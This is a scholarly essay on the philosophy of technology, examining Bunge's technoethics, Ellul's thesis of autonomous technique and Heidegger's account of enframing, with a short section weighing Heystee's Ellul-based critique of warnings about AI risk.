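These claims are consistent if a technology includes the goal that its designers pursue. A technological rule has the form "to get G, do M", so the goal G is part of the rule. Engineering in general has no particular goal and is not wrong as such, but the design of extermination camps has a goal, and anyone who dropped it would no longer be designing extermination camps. Technology as a whole is ambivalent because it includes both this branch and the design of water filters. This reading explains why Bunge thinks that the only way to eliminate evil technology is to give up evil goals.

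Bunge says that values are properties that people and other animals assign to things, not entities, which is close to Pitt's view. This is presumably why he describes the technology of killing as evil by any moral code except that of mass murderers. He means that anyone with a decent moral code would judge it evil, not that evil is inherent in the objects themselves.

The reading works well for death camps but less well for weapons. Bunge accepts that nations have a right to defend themselves by force, so an engineer could design an anti-aircraft gun for a goal that Bunge considers legitimate. He replies that experts in killing tend to recommend attack as the best defence, and that any local war could now become a nuclear one. These are good reasons to keep such experts away from decisions about war, but they do not show that every weapon is inherently evil. Defoliants are also a poor example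 of an inherently evil technology, since one of the two herbicides in Agent Orange, which American forces sprayed over Vietnam, is a common weedkiller.

Bunge also argues that the deaths and destruction weapons cause far outweigh any useful by-products of weapons research. That is probably true of much weapons research, but weighing effects can lead to different conclusions about different weapons. He would have done better to call a technology inherently evil only when no decent moral code could accept its defining goal, and to treat other weapons as ambivalent.

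Cupani reports that Bunge considered the belief in neutral technology especially harmful. Bunge even thought that technology contained an implicit moral code, which sets human beings apart from nature, permits them to subdue it and frees them from responsibility for the results. Some of his remarks can still make him sound like a believer in neutral tools. When Drago asked whether technology could end hunger, he answered that it could be a tool but that only politics can solve social problems. His answer was about how much technology can achieve without politics, not about whether it is morally neutral. Bunge also denied that technology was autonomous, because people produce and control it. These views put him in the same box of Feenberg's table as Feenberg himself, among those who think technology is value-laden but under human control.

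### Whose interests should come first?

Bunge asks us to imagine a team of engineers designing an industrial plant. The management (M) wants the plant to be efficient and profitable, the workers (W) want good conditions, and the neighbours (N) want no pollution. Other engineers (T) hope for an advanced design, and consumers (C) want useful products at reasonable prices. Beyond these five groups, the unemployed hope for jobs, suppliers for orders, banks for a client and the government for revenue.

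The engineers cannot satisfy everyone, so any design favours some groups over others. Bunge concludes that they are making a moral decision whether or not they realise it. He describes three moral codes they might follow. Private interest morality puts the management first, and professional interest morality puts fellow engineers first. Public interest morality, which he says would prevail in an ideal society, has a complete ranking:

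C > N > W > M > T.

The following invented numbers show how much each group would gain or lose from three possible designs.

| Group | Basic plant | Plant with filters | Showcase plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Neighbours | −8 | 4 | 3 |
| Workers | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Management | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Other engineers | 2 | 4 | 9 |

An engineer who puts the management first will choose the basic plant, and one who wants to impress colleagues will choose the showcase. An engineer who follows the public interest ranking will also choose the basic plant if consumers come strictly first and the other groups matter only when consumers are indifferent. Its products are slightly cheaper, so it ranks higher even though, compared with the filtered plant, it would leave the neighbours 12 units worse off and consumers only 1 unit better off.

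Bunge probably did not intend this. Suppose instead that the ranking determines weights, so that each unit counts five times for consumers, four times for neighbours, and so on down to once for other engineers. The basic plant now scores 30 − 32 + 9 + 18 + 2 = 27. The filtered plant scores 73 and the showcase 55, so the engineers should fit the filters. But Bunge ranks the groups without saying how much more one group's interests matter than another's. The engineers need to know this, because different weights could change the result.

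### Weighing means, goals and side effects

Bunge also wanted to model moral rules on technological ones. An engineer planning to generate electric power works out which means would produce it, what else they would produce, and whether the result is worth having. Bunge thought people should defend moral rules in the same way, with scientific knowledge and explicit values, instead of treating them as commands.

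He tried to express this mathematically. Let M now stand for the means, G for the goal and S for the side effect, with values *m*, *g* and *s*. The rule "to get G and S, do M" rests on the law "if M, then G and S", and *f* is the value of knowing that law. Bunge assumes that the opposite of something has the opposite value and that the values of different things add up. Logically, "if M, then G and S" is equivalent to "either not M, or both G and S". Its value is therefore

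*f* = −*m* + *g* + *s*, or *m* + *f* = *g* + *s*.

Bunge describes this as a balance between total input and total output, and derives three rules from it: to evaluate a goal together with its side effects, to use only worthy means and the best available knowledge, and to avoid any action whose output does not balance its input.

The first rule can change a decision. Suppose that the plant's products are worth 10 units and that the basic plant costs 5 to build. Filters cost another 2. If the engineers ignore pollution, the basic plant is better, with a net benefit of 5 against 3. But suppose that pollution does 4 units of damage without filters and 1 unit with them. The net benefits are then

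10 − 4 − 5 = 1 for the basic plant, and

10 − 1 − 7 = 2 for the plant with filters.

If the damage were 12 and no filter could reduce it, *g* + *s* would be −2, and the plant would not be worth having even if it cost nothing. An engineer who left the damage out of the calculation would make a technical mistake as well as a moral one, and Bunge thought the two were becoming hard to tell apart.

The equation adds little to this and causes problems for the third rule. If *m* + *f* always equals *g* + *s*, input always balances output, and the rule forbids nothing. In the example, *f* is whatever makes the two sides equal, which is 1 for the basic plant and 2 for the filtered one. To forbid anything, the rule has to compare *g* + *s* with *m* alone. Bunge is also unclear about what *m* is, since he treats a high value sometimes as a ruinous cost and sometimes as a sign of worthy means. And his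 assumptions give "G or S" the same value as "G and S", as if a job or a house were worth as much as a job and a house. He admits that his algebra is too coarse because it does not distinguish "and" from "or", and says he is developing a better one.

### Can science say what is worth wanting?

A more basic difficulty is where the numbers come from. The neighbours might put the damage at 12 and the management at 4. Martín Solano (2017) argues in *Sobre técnica e ideología* that technology belongs entirely to science except for the valuation of ends, which technology cannot do without. He assigns this valuation to ideology, meaning a system of convictions that people can reason about but that is not knowledge. In his view, Bunge sometimes separates questions of efficiency from moral questions and sometimes conflates them.

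Bunge expected an objection of this kind. He points out in the 1975 paper that engineers and managers make explicit value judgements every day. He adds that goals are part of the natural world, since even a furnace with a thermostat has a state that it "ought" to reach. But a thermostat works as well at 40°C as at 20°C, so the fact that it works does not show which temperature is better for the people in the room.

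Bunge gives a better answer in his later work. Gómez (2020), in *Mario Bunge*, explains that Bunge considered some values, such as health, security and peace, objective because they are rooted in biological and social needs. We can then test a moral norm by asking whether it fits higher principles and the best available knowledge, and whether it contributes to people's well-being. This is persuasive in many cases. For example, a doctor's claim that starvation is bad for children expresses more than personal taste.

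It does not settle the dispute over the plant, though, because clean air for the neighbours and jobs for the unemployed both meet real needs. Scientists can estimate how many people will fall ill and how many will find work, but these estimates do not determine how many jobs are worth one illness. Gómez notes that Bunge himself accepted that objective values can conflict. So Martín Solano is right that the final ranking needs more than science, even if science can rule out many bad rankings.

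By 1999 Bunge had conceded part of this. In 1975 he had said that a rational moral rule has exactly the same structure as a technological one and that both rest on scientific laws. In the later paper he says that moral norms are "at least so far" not justified in that way, and that people can defend them only by their consequences and by general principles such as the Golden Rule.

### Orders, vetoes and rule by experts

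If an engineer designs something harmful because an employer or a government ordered it, Bunge holds the engineer responsible too. As he describes it, engineers excuse themselves by saying they were mere instruments and so bear no responsibility. He points out that people who say this when things go wrong still accept praise when their work succeeds. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, also said he had followed orders.

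Bunge holds technologists responsible mainly because they make deliberate decisions in the light of some moral code, even if it is a bad one. He adds that engineers and managers wield tremendous power, or help to build it up, which increases their responsibility. An engineer who receives an evil order can refuse it, resign, sabotage the project or fight it. Bunge admits that the engineer may suffer for this, but says that any responsible position carries risk.

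This is convincing when someone who refuses would lose their job, but less so when they would be killed. The Nuremberg Principles, which the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 1950, also reject superior orders as a defence, but only if a moral choice was in fact possible. Responsibility also depends on knowledge, since someone who designs one valve for a large plant may not know what the plant will make. Bunge saves his harshest term, "public criminal", for those who knowingly make people's lives worse or deceive them, but he would not excuse engineers for not knowing if they never asked. He complains that professional codes of conduct cover minor matters and leave out major ones.

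Bunge relies on outside control as well as the technologist's conscience. Large projects, such as dams, change both nature and society, so he argues that the affected community has a right to place them under the control of other specialists, including public health officials, city planners and conservationists. This control includes the power to veto a project if its harm is likely to outweigh its benefits. Engineers who want to please their employer are badly placed to judge that, and they are not trained to judge every kind of harm.

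Bunge concludes from this that good technology requires "global technocracy", by which he means rule by experts in all fields of human action, not just engineers. He reasons that if no one specialist understands all the effects of a large project, specialists of every kind should decide together. He calls this a promise and not a threat, "particularly" if the experts answer to the public.

Vajont shows what is wrong with giving experts the final decision. Both the company and the state had experts, and one of the state's experts, who saw no immediate danger in 1961, was later convicted. Bunge could fairly say that many of these experts depended on the company and that a better panel would have included people from other fields. But when experts have the final decision, their mistakes and loyalties also become a source of risk. The people of Longarone needed someone with the power to overrule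 the experts, so public control would have been essential for them.

Experts may also undervalue ways of life they do not share. Cupani criticises Bunge for assuming that tradition means backwardness, and for overlooking how technology can break up the cultures it enters. An expert who makes that assumption will treat the loss of a way of life as a small side effect, or not count it at all. Bunge later recognised some of this damage. In his prologue to Quintanilla's *Tecnología* (2017), he describes how contact with Europeans and their artefacts brought disease, alcoholism and the abuse of firearms to the indigenous peoples of North America.

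According to Cupani, Bunge also came to oppose technocracy and to insist that citizens decide political questions themselves. He proposed instead a participatory democracy that would make technology serve everyone. Martín Solano quotes a 1985 passage in which Bunge says that social engineering without democracy leads to tyranny, while democracy without social engineering is blind. This later position fits the right of veto better than his earlier conclusion did, because it leaves experts to estimate the effects and the public to decide whether to accept them.

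### Bunge on Heidegger and autonomous technology

Bunge dismissed the philosophers who saw technology itself as the danger. In the 2017 prologue he says that the philosophy of technology first became well known through Heidegger's "anti-technological diatribes", and that nobody took it seriously until 1966. He adds that most people in the field were technophobes inspired by Heidegger or Christian philosophy. In the 1999 paper he similarly complains that existentialism and hermeneutics, the study of interpretation, leave students unable to discuss the problems that technology raises. These remarks are insults more than arguments, and they do not address anything specific that Heidegger wrote. Neither text mentions Ellul.

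Bunge argues that technology is not autonomous, since people produce and control it. But those who call technology autonomous accept that people produce it and dispute only whether people control it.

Bunge's own description of working life gives them some support. In 1975 he wrote that scientists, engineers and managers must "play blind" to suffering to do their jobs efficiently, and that little besides their own conscience stops them from doing socially harmful work. If that is true, an engineer who takes his advice will often be less efficient than a colleague who ignores it, and an employer who cares mainly about efficiency will prefer the colleague.

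## Ellul: technique as a self-directing system

If rival firms all hire for efficiency, even an employer who is not greedy may have to choose the more efficient engineer to stay in business. Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) thought that the preference for efficiency had spread from industry to almost every part of life, and that nobody could overrule it any longer. He taught history and sociology at the University of Bordeaux and had been a leader in the French Resistance. His main book on technique appeared in French in 1954 and in English in 1964, as *The Technological Society*. The novelist Aldous Huxley had recommended it to an American research centre, as Elwell (2026) recounts in *Technique and Control*.

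### What counts as technique

Ellul defines technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity, at a given stage of development (quoted in Heystee, 2023, *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*). Technique includes machines, but also filing systems, advertising campaigns and training programmes for athletes. Elwell divides it into physical technologies, organisations such as bureaucracies, and the goal-directed way of thinking that goes with both. He compares Ellul with the German sociologist Max Weber, who argued that people in modern societies increasingly act by calculating how to reach a goal, and less from custom, values or feeling.

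People have always had techniques in the ordinary sense, such as striking a flint to get a spark. Ellul thought older societies kept them within limits. People applied methods to few purposes, made little effort to improve them and seldom learned methods from distant peoples, so they could fit their methods to the life they already led. He believed this changed around 1800 because five conditions happened to coincide: long technical experience, a growing population, a suitable economy, a society flexible enough to reshape, and a clear intention to apply technique. Heidegger, by contrast, saw modern technology as the outcome of a very long history.

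### From efficient choices to a system

Ellul discusses the rationality and artificiality of modern technique only briefly, because he thought readers already understood them. Technique is rational in that people replace habit and knack with steps they can state, measure and repeat. In the division of labour, one of his examples, a manager breaks a job into parts and sets a standard for each, so the result depends less on who does the work. Technique is artificial in that people come to live among things they have made. His example is a hydroelectric scheme, where engineers lead a waterfall into pipes. In modern cities, Ellul writes in *The Technological Society* (1964), "there is no more day or night or heat or cold".

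Ellul argues that the choice between methods becomes automatic. Once people have measured which method is most efficient, they have nothing left to decide, just as nobody decides that four is greater than three. He says that when surgeons become able to perform a previously impossible operation, performing it is not a choice. This claim is too strong even for surgery, since patients refuse feasible operations every day.

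The comparison with arithmetic also leaves out a step. Suppose that a factory can make the same batch of chairs in two ways. Method A takes 50 hours of labour and 40 sacks of coal, and method B takes 80 hours and 20 sacks. If an hour and a sack each cost £1, then A costs £90 and B costs £100, so A is more efficient. Now suppose that parliament taxes smoke and a sack of coal comes to cost £2. The costs become

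50 + (40 × 2) = £130 for A, and

80 + (20 × 2) = £120 for B.

The manager's choice is still automatic, but it changed because parliament decided that clean air was worth something. Ellul could reply that parliament will ask experts to calculate the tax, but those experts, like Bunge's engineers, would still need somebody to decide how much each harm matters.

Ellul uses "self-augmentation" to mean that each technical advance creates problems that only further technique can solve. One of his examples is computers, which he called "thinking machines". People had built a technical environment too demanding to manage unaided, and technicians proposed new machines to mediate between people and that environment. Ellul thought this merely added techniques of a second degree. He also believed that technical progress speeds up because an advance in one field opens up work in several others. Simple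 arithmetic makes this plausible, since ten methods can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190. Even if very few pairs are useful, doubling the number of methods more than quadruples the opportunities. Heystee adds that Ellul accepted that particular fields stall from time to time.

Techniques in different fields also come to depend on each other. In Ellul's example, once machinery became more productive, businesses needed new commercial methods to sell what it made. Mass production and consumption brought people into cities. The cities needed planners, and the people living there needed mass entertainment to make city life bearable. Schools then had to train a workforce for all of this. Nobody needs to have planned the sequence, since at each step people were dealing with a problem the previous step had created.

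Ellul calls technique universal because it has spread both across the world and into every kind of activity. In the 1950s, for example, ships, ports and railways already had to fit together whatever country they were in. He thought even artists could not ignore the methods of finance and communication that brought their work to the public. The geographical spread is hard to dispute, but it is less clear that the demand for efficiency affects a novel just because its publisher uses spreadsheets.

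### Autonomous from what?

Ellul concludes that technique has become autonomous. He means that economics, politics and morality no longer determine how technique develops, and that it now determines much about them. He hardly argues for this separately, because he thinks it follows from the features he has already described.

According to Heystee, Ellul thinks factory owners brought workers into towns because of a technical problem, how to distribute and consume all the goods that factories could now produce. He considers this a more basic cause than the economic motive many people would cite, the owners' wish to make money. But distribution and consumption were a problem largely because the owners wanted to sell those goods.

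Some of the history Elwell cites also counts against Ellul. He draws on Elizabeth Eisenstein's work on early printing shops, which were capitalist businesses whose overheads and debts forced them to keep looking for new markets. Churches, states and scholars used the press for their own purposes. Elwell also notes that the Allied armies' need for artillery calculations in the Second World War led to the early computer ENIAC. He says Ellul acknowledges such influences but tends to play them down. Governments paid for ENIAC because they were at war. Ellul could reply that aiming artillery is also a technical problem, which is true, but that doesn't explain why governments chose this problem over the many others at the time.

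Ellul is more convincing about politics. Hanks and Hanks (2015), in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, explain that engineers, managers, officials and politicians each understand and control only a small part of a large technical system. A minister may be able to close one power station but cannot easily change how a country heats its homes, which depends on decisions thousands of people have already made. This shows that control is difficult and slow, but it does not show that technique develops independently of politics.

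Ellul argues that technique is autonomous from morality because people judge technical work by technical standards and regard objections on other grounds as irrelevant. He adds that people eventually come to define "good" as success by those standards. He therefore thinks it is no longer useful to ask whether technique is neutral, since people have lost an independent standard for judging it.

Ellul often writes as if technique wanted things, but Heystee insists that Ellul does not believe technique exists apart from what people and machines do. Ellul is also not talking about machine autonomy, since even clerks using paper forms can be part of a self-directing technique.

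He also accepts that individuals can choose to live inefficiently, and that some do, though he thinks they have little influence. In his foreword to the American edition, he named three things that would prove his forecast wrong: a general war that destroyed technological society, an intervention by God, or a growing number of people who saw the threat and resolved to change the course of events. The third is hard to reconcile with the final chapter, where Ellul says of the technical world that it is "vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided". The two passages are consistent if he is describing what happens as long as most people go along with it, rather than a law that holds whatever people do.

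### Can a technique be put to better use?

For Ellul, a technique is a method of doing something, so it already is a use. He therefore thinks that people misunderstand technique when they propose, as they usually do, to keep a technology's benefits and avoid its harms by using it better. He takes the example of a man who could drive his car to work or kill his neighbour with it. According to Heystee, Ellul denies that the killing is a misuse of technique, because it is not an application of technique. The technique of driving is the efficient way of getting about by car, together with its effects, rather than a neutral method to which the driver gives a good or bad purpose.

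Ellul locates the risk in technique that works as it should. Motor traffic produces noise, fumes and sprawling suburbs even when every car is in good repair and every driver is sober. Nobody has to intend the harm, as with the outboard motors on the lake. The fishing households there could still set a limit, but Ellul doubts that a modern society can keep the effects it likes and refuse the others, because the techniques that produce them depend on one another.

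Part of Ellul's argument is true only by definition. If only the efficient use counts as technique, then technique has no bad uses in the moralist's sense, but we cannot infer from this whether people will use cars to get to work or to kill. Poison gas is as much a product of rational method as fertiliser is, so Ellul cannot say that efficiency alone picks out one use of chemistry, because someone must first want either to grow crops or to kill people.

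Ellul's argument also rests on a historical claim, that people cannot get the good techniques without going through the bad ones. His main example is nuclear energy, where he argued that research had to pass through the atomic bomb before it could reach industrial power, because the technical problems of the bomb came first. But engineers had working reactors before they had a bomb. Enrico Fermi's team ran a controlled chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, more than two and a half years before the first bomb test, and the plutonium for that test came from reactors. Engineers built these reactors in wartime for a government that wanted the bomb, which is a political cause of the kind Ellul thinks secondary.

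Ellul is right that nuclear weapons and nuclear power share knowledge, materials and equipment, so it is hard to spread one without making the other easier to develop. This is a reason to consider them together, but it does not mean that the bomb was a necessary stage in developing nuclear power.

### Goals that follow the means

Ellul returned to the subject in *The Technological System*, which appeared in English in 1980. In a passage that Elwell quotes, he describes technology as an "organism" that tends "toward closure and self-determination". Elwell judges that the later books add more detail than insight. Ellul also describes what he calls the absence of feedback in *The Technological System*. He thinks that when a technology does damage, people seldom change what caused it and instead add another technique to deal with the damage. Hanks and Hanks give the example of acid rain, to which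 governments and power companies responded with smokestack scrubbers and emissions trading while coal burning continued.

Sometimes such a remedy is adequate, as when a scrubber removes the sulphur. But Ellul worried that people who always look for the next remedy stop asking what the whole effort is for. Even comfort, which once seemed an obvious aim of technology, could be sacrificed to that effort. He pointed to the scientists who lived in isolation in the desert at Los Alamos because their experiments were dangerous.

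Ellul also rejected the proposal that science should work out the goals. He expected technicians who tried this to count only the needs they could measure and dismiss the rest as dreams. His objection is a serious difficulty for Bunge, who hoped that knowledge of human needs could support moral rules.

In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977), the political theorist who later made Moses's bridges famous, worked out more carefully how goals come to follow means. He called this reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to suit the means available. Education is again an example. Hanks and Hanks say that "educated" now means having measurable and marketable skills instead of wisdom.

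They also discuss a law that illustrates reverse adaptation in politics. In 1957 the United States Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped what the operator of a nuclear power plant would have to pay after an accident. Full insurance would otherwise have cost too much for private companies to go ahead. Congress changed the liability rules so that companies could build the plants, when it could have taken the price of insurance as a sign that they were too dangerous.

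However, identifiable people did this. Companies lobbied for nuclear power and legislators voted for the cap, so the outcome could equally be explained as an influential industry getting what it wanted. Reverse adaptation is a real danger whether or not anyone controls technology as a whole, and a powerful group often decides how everyone else will adapt.

Winner's other useful idea is technological drift. People introduce many technologies, each for a limited purpose, and together these produce a result that nobody foresaw or intended. Suppose that families, each for good reasons, buy cars and move to houses with gardens further out of town. Shops follow them, and after thirty years too few people live near any one station to fill an underground railway, though nobody chose that outcome.

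Drift supports Ellul's claim that technique is out of control, but not his claim that it moves towards greater efficiency. A process can be out of control without having a definite direction. If technique did move towards efficiency, we would not expect it to produce a city where everyone sits in traffic for two hours a day.

### Does the theory explain too much?

Oberdiek (1990), in *Technology*, objects that Ellul's approach seems to explain so much that it explains nothing. The American environmental laws of the 1960s and 1970s, for example, look like a case of citizens restraining industry. A follower of Ellul can say that officials enforce these laws with measurements, permits and filters, which are also techniques. If the campaign had failed, the same person could have said that technique had overridden a moral objection. If Ellul's theory fits both outcomes, it gives us no reason to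 expect one more than the other.

Hanks and Hanks answer that Ellul never denied that social movements could change things for the better, and that he was describing the larger tendency within which they work. This is a fair account of what he meant, but it does not answer the objection unless someone can say how many successful movements would show that the tendency does not exist.

The breadth of Ellul's word "technique" makes matters worse, because almost any cause of social change then counts as technical. Winner points out that the word "technology" had broadened in the same way. Webster's dictionary defined it in 1909 as the science of the industrial arts, while the 1961 edition included all the means by which a people provides itself with material goods.

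Oberdiek also complains that Ellul treats technology as if it were a person. Some of Ellul's sentences remain true when restated without the personification. "Technique demands more technique" can become "people who have adopted one method often run into problems that they can solve most easily by adopting another", which is true and explains something. But "Technique tolerates no judgment from without" means, in plain terms, that engineers and managers ignore moral objections, which only some of them do. The personification makes a tendency with many exceptions sound like a single, absolute will.

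Oberdiek observes that people who think technology is autonomous and people who think it is neutral agree that scientists and engineers bear little responsibility for what they invent. The first group blames the system, and the second blames the user. Bunge would have agreed with Oberdiek that both views assign too little responsibility to the designer.

Roden, in *In and Out of Control*, tries to keep what is sound in Ellul's theory without the idea that technique rules people. He rejects Ellul's claim that technique is essentially the pursuit of efficiency. But he defends a version of Ellul's account of the conditions under which techniques grow and people lose control of them. His version rests on the fact that people can copy a technique from one setting to another.

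Double-entry bookkeeping shows how this might work. Italian merchants used it in the Middle Ages to keep track of trade. Because anyone can learn it from a manual, it spread to people the merchants never met, and whose aims they might not have shared. No one could withdraw it now. An accountant can use it for a bank or an orphanage, so its spread does not commit the world to any one set of values. Roden concludes that technical change may well be self-augmenting and uncontrollable, as Ellul said, but sees no grounds for thinking that it prescribes particular values.

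This seems the most defensible form of the theory, but it requires Ellul to give up much of his position. If the same technique can serve different purposes in different settings, it is not identical with any one use. And if it prescribes no particular values, it cannot have become the judge of what is moral. The remaining claim is an ordinary causal one, which evidence could support or refute.

To test the autonomy thesis, someone would first have to define efficiency without inferring it from what people chose. A society would then be evidence against Ellul if it knew of a more efficient method, could afford it, and rejected it on moral grounds for decades while its rivals used it. So would two countries with the same machines and expertise that developed lastingly different technologies because their citizens voted differently, since he held that only the existing state of technique determines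 what comes next. A single case would not be enough, because he allows for exceptions, but the thesis would be false if such cases were common in matters as important as energy or weapons. If societies nearly always abandoned their refusals once a rival gained an advantage, Ellul would be right about the tendency, even if he was wrong that people had stopped making choices.

### Is AI development already out of control?

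Heystee applies Ellul to warnings about AI. His main targets are the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) considers what might happen if people built a machine far more intelligent than themselves, and the Center for AI Safety, an organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI. Both fear a system that pursues the wrong goal and that nobody can stop. In Bostrom's example, a machine told to make paperclips turns the whole planet into a paperclip factory.

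Heystee argues that these writers treat something that has already happened as a future danger. He calls a thing out of control if it acts against human interests or purposes and there is no obvious way to make it serve them again. He says technique already meets this description. He avoids the word "rogue" because it suggests open conflict, whereas most people have learned to want what technique provides.

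Heystee argues that Bostrom and the Center make three mistakes. They look for a single machine that someone could identify or switch off, although technique is spread throughout society. They assume that people can still steer AI towards its benefits and away from its dangers. And they imply that people are in control for now. He expects calls for a pause in AI research to have little effect, since developers respond to technical problems that earlier techniques have created. He also says that, on Ellul's view, AI arose from the need to process large amounts of data, not from curiosity or financial incentives. It is hard to believe that money mattered so little, since companies expect to sell the results.

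Heystee's definition also raises a problem. If people have come to want what technique provides, it must act against interests they fail to recognise rather than against their purposes. Heystee needs to say what those interests are and how he knows. Ellul, a Christian, drew his answer from his beliefs about what human beings are for, but a reader who does not share those beliefs will want a different one.

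Even if Heystee is right about technique, he and Bostrom are mostly describing different dangers. Bostrom fears that one system might act against everyone's wishes and perhaps kill them, while Heystee fears that people will live, fairly contentedly, for ends they never chose. A society that had deliberated carefully could still build the paperclip machine through a programming error, and Ellul's technological society could last for centuries without losing control of any machine. The remedies also differ. Better methods for controlling a machine, which Ellul would count as more technique, would not help people whose goals had already narrowed to fit their tools.

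Heystee accepts part of this. He says he does not mean to dismiss the danger of a rogue superintelligence and is willing to defer to the experts on how likely it is. He objects that attention to this danger may lead people to believe that they are in control today.

The two dangers do overlap where steering technology is concerned. Suppose that engineers learn how to make a powerful AI system safe, but the safe version takes a year longer to build. The knowledge will help only if developers can wait that long, and a developer who expects a competitor to go ahead may be unable to. Heystee points out that the Center for AI Safety warns that competition is all too likely to drive AI development at the expense of human safety, so the Center has not overlooked Ellul's problem as completely as he suggests. But its warning is about competition between companies and between states, which people can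 identify and regulate, whereas Ellul's technique is not a specific actor that anyone could regulate.

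## Heidegger: the danger in how technology makes things appear

Ellul was concerned with how people choose between methods. Martin Heidegger (1889–1976), who taught philosophy at the University of Freiburg, thought the trouble starts before any choice, with how things appear to people. If a landowner can see a forest only as tonnes of wood, she has already lost something, however carefully she chooses which trees to cut.

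Heidegger first presented this idea in 1949 to a group of businessmen in Bremen. Four years later he reworked the talk for students and teachers at the Bavarian Academy of Fine Arts in Munich, according to Philosophy Now's *Heidegger and Faulkner Against Modern Technology*. He published it in 1954. The essay is hard to read, partly because Heidegger gives familiar German words new meanings.

### A correct but insufficient definition

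Heidegger begins *The Question Concerning Technology* with two statements he expects everyone to accept, that technology is a means to an end and that it is a human activity. Together they make up the instrumental view. He calls this view correct and says it covers a jet aircraft or a power station as well as a sawmill in the Black Forest. But he also says technology has the worst hold on us when we regard it as neutral.

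He can say both because he distinguishes what is correct from what is true. A correct statement describes a real feature of something, but we may still not know what the thing is. It is correct that people eat together at weddings, but someone who knew only that would not know what a wedding is. Heidegger thinks it is correct in the same way to call technology "a means to an end." He holds that the essence of technology is not itself anything technological, so we cannot find it by studying turbines more closely.

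People who think of technology as a means conclude that they need to master it, and they try harder the more it seems to slip out of their control. Heidegger suspects that this wish for mastery is part of the problem, because it is another way of treating the world as something to manage.

### What a silversmith does

Heidegger next asks what it is for a means to bring about an end. He goes back to Aristotle's four causes, which he explains with a silver chalice. The chalice owes its existence to the silver, the shape of a chalice, the religious rite it is for, and the silversmith. Today most people would call only the smith a cause, because they think of causing as making something happen. Heidegger claims that the Greeks regarded all four as responsible for the chalice. The smith considers the other three and brings them together, so that something new comes into view.

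He therefore describes making as a kind of "revealing", or bringing to light. He applies the Greek word *poiesis* to the work of poets and craftsmen, and even to a flower coming into bloom. *Techne*, the origin of the word "technology", meant a kind of knowledge. A shipbuilder, for example, has to see in advance what the timber could become. Heidegger concludes that technology is a way in which things appear, and that using tools is only part of it.

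Making things surely depends on how the maker sees them. A carpenter may see a plank as a future shelf, while a cold hiker may see it as firewood. But we cannot learn what a power station is from the history of a Greek word. Heidegger recognises that his account might seem to suit only handicrafts, so he gives a separate account of modern technology.

### The power plant on the Rhine

Heidegger contrasts an old windmill with a coal mine. The windmill's sails turn when the wind blows, but the miller does not store the wind's energy. A mining company digs up coal and stockpiles it so that it is ready whenever a factory needs heat. Heidegger says that modern technology "challenges" nature, meaning that people treat nature as a supply of energy to extract and store. He thinks farming has changed in the same way. A peasant used to sow grain and watch over it as it grew, whereas modern agriculture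 is a mechanised food industry.

His main example is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. The pressure of the water turns turbines, which drive machines that generate current, and cables carry the current to wherever someone wants it. An old wooden bridge had joined the banks for hundreds of years, and its builders fitted it to the river. Heidegger thinks the power plant reverses this relation. The river is now a supplier of water power because the plant needs it to be. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) explains that the bridge, by contrast, invites people to contemplate the water's beauty.

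Heidegger also compares this Rhine with the one in "The Rhine", a hymn by the poet Friedrich Hölderlin. He expects someone to object that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape. He replies that perhaps it is, but only as a sight that the holiday industry provides for tour groups. However, a tourist who arrives in a tour company's coach may still find the river beautiful, and the company's profit does not show that she sees it as a commodity.

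Heidegger's word for what things become is *Bestand*, translated as "standing-reserve", which means roughly stock on call. An airliner on a runway is stock in this sense because every part of it has to be ready for take-off. He calls the machine "completely unautonomous" because it has a place only within a system of ordering things and having them ready. Enframing is his name for the way of revealing in which everything appears as stock. The German word, *Gestell*, ordinarily means a frame or rack, such as one for books.

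### People as stock

People come to appear in the same way. Heidegger cites the phrase "human resources" and talk of a clinic's supply of patients. He also describes a forester who measures felled timber and walks the same paths as his grandfather did, but now works to the demands of the timber industry, whether he knows it or not. The industry supplies cellulose for paper, which goes to newspapers and magazines. These supply their readers with opinions, so that public opinion too is available on demand.

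The grandfather presumably sold timber as well, so the change must be in how far other people's orders determine the work. Heidegger does not say how far is too far. He says that people never become mere stock, because they also do the ordering. A personnel manager, for example, may move staff around like supplies while someone else does the same to her.

### Why lethal machines are not the chief danger

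For Heidegger, the main threat is that people could lose the ability to experience anything except as stock. He writes that "there is no demonry of technology," and he does not see machines that might kill people as the main danger. He knew such machines existed, and mentions that people can release atomic energy for destruction as well as for peaceful use.

Heidegger argues that enframing also hides the fact that it is one way of seeing among others, so people take "stock" to be simply what a river or a patient is. They are less able than someone with an ordinary prejudice to discover that things can be seen differently. They also feel like lords of the earth, because everything they meet seems to be their own product. He thinks even theologians risk reducing God to a mere cause if they understand everything through cause and effect.

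By this standard, the Vajont dam would have been dangerous even if Monte Toc had never moved. It seems strange to put that danger ahead of almost 2,000 deaths. A defender can say that Heidegger means a deeper danger, not a more urgent one, but his ranking is doubtful even on his own terms. He says that revealing needs human beings, so a war that killed everyone would end every way of revealing, whereas people living under enframing might one day recover. He would have done better to call enframing a separate danger that safer machines would not reduce.

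### Neither mastery nor fate

Heidegger denies that people control how things appear to them. He says Plato responded to a world that already appeared in the light of Ideas, and did not cause it to appear that way. Similarly, engineers work within enframing and did not bring it about. Yet Heidegger calls this a "destining" that is "never a fate that compels". He rejects both pushing on blindly with technology and cursing it as the work of the devil.

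A free relation to technology would be something like the relation a person can have to their native language. Nobody chooses their native language, and it makes some thoughts easier to express than others, but it does not dictate what anyone says. Someone who learns that other languages divide up the world differently can keep speaking their own and be less captive to it. In a 1955 speech, Heidegger described this free relation to technology as saying both yes and no to technical devices, so that people use them but can also let go of them.

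The phrase "saving power" comes from Hölderlin, who wrote that it grows where the danger is. Heidegger reasons that anyone who notices enframing also notices that things can appear in more than one way, and that human beings have a part in this. He thinks that reflection can help, but that human action alone cannot remove the danger. He also looks to art, because the Greeks used *techne* for art as well as craft, though he says nobody can tell whether art will succeed. Feenberg's *The Question Concerning Technê* calls these closing reflections "doubtful".

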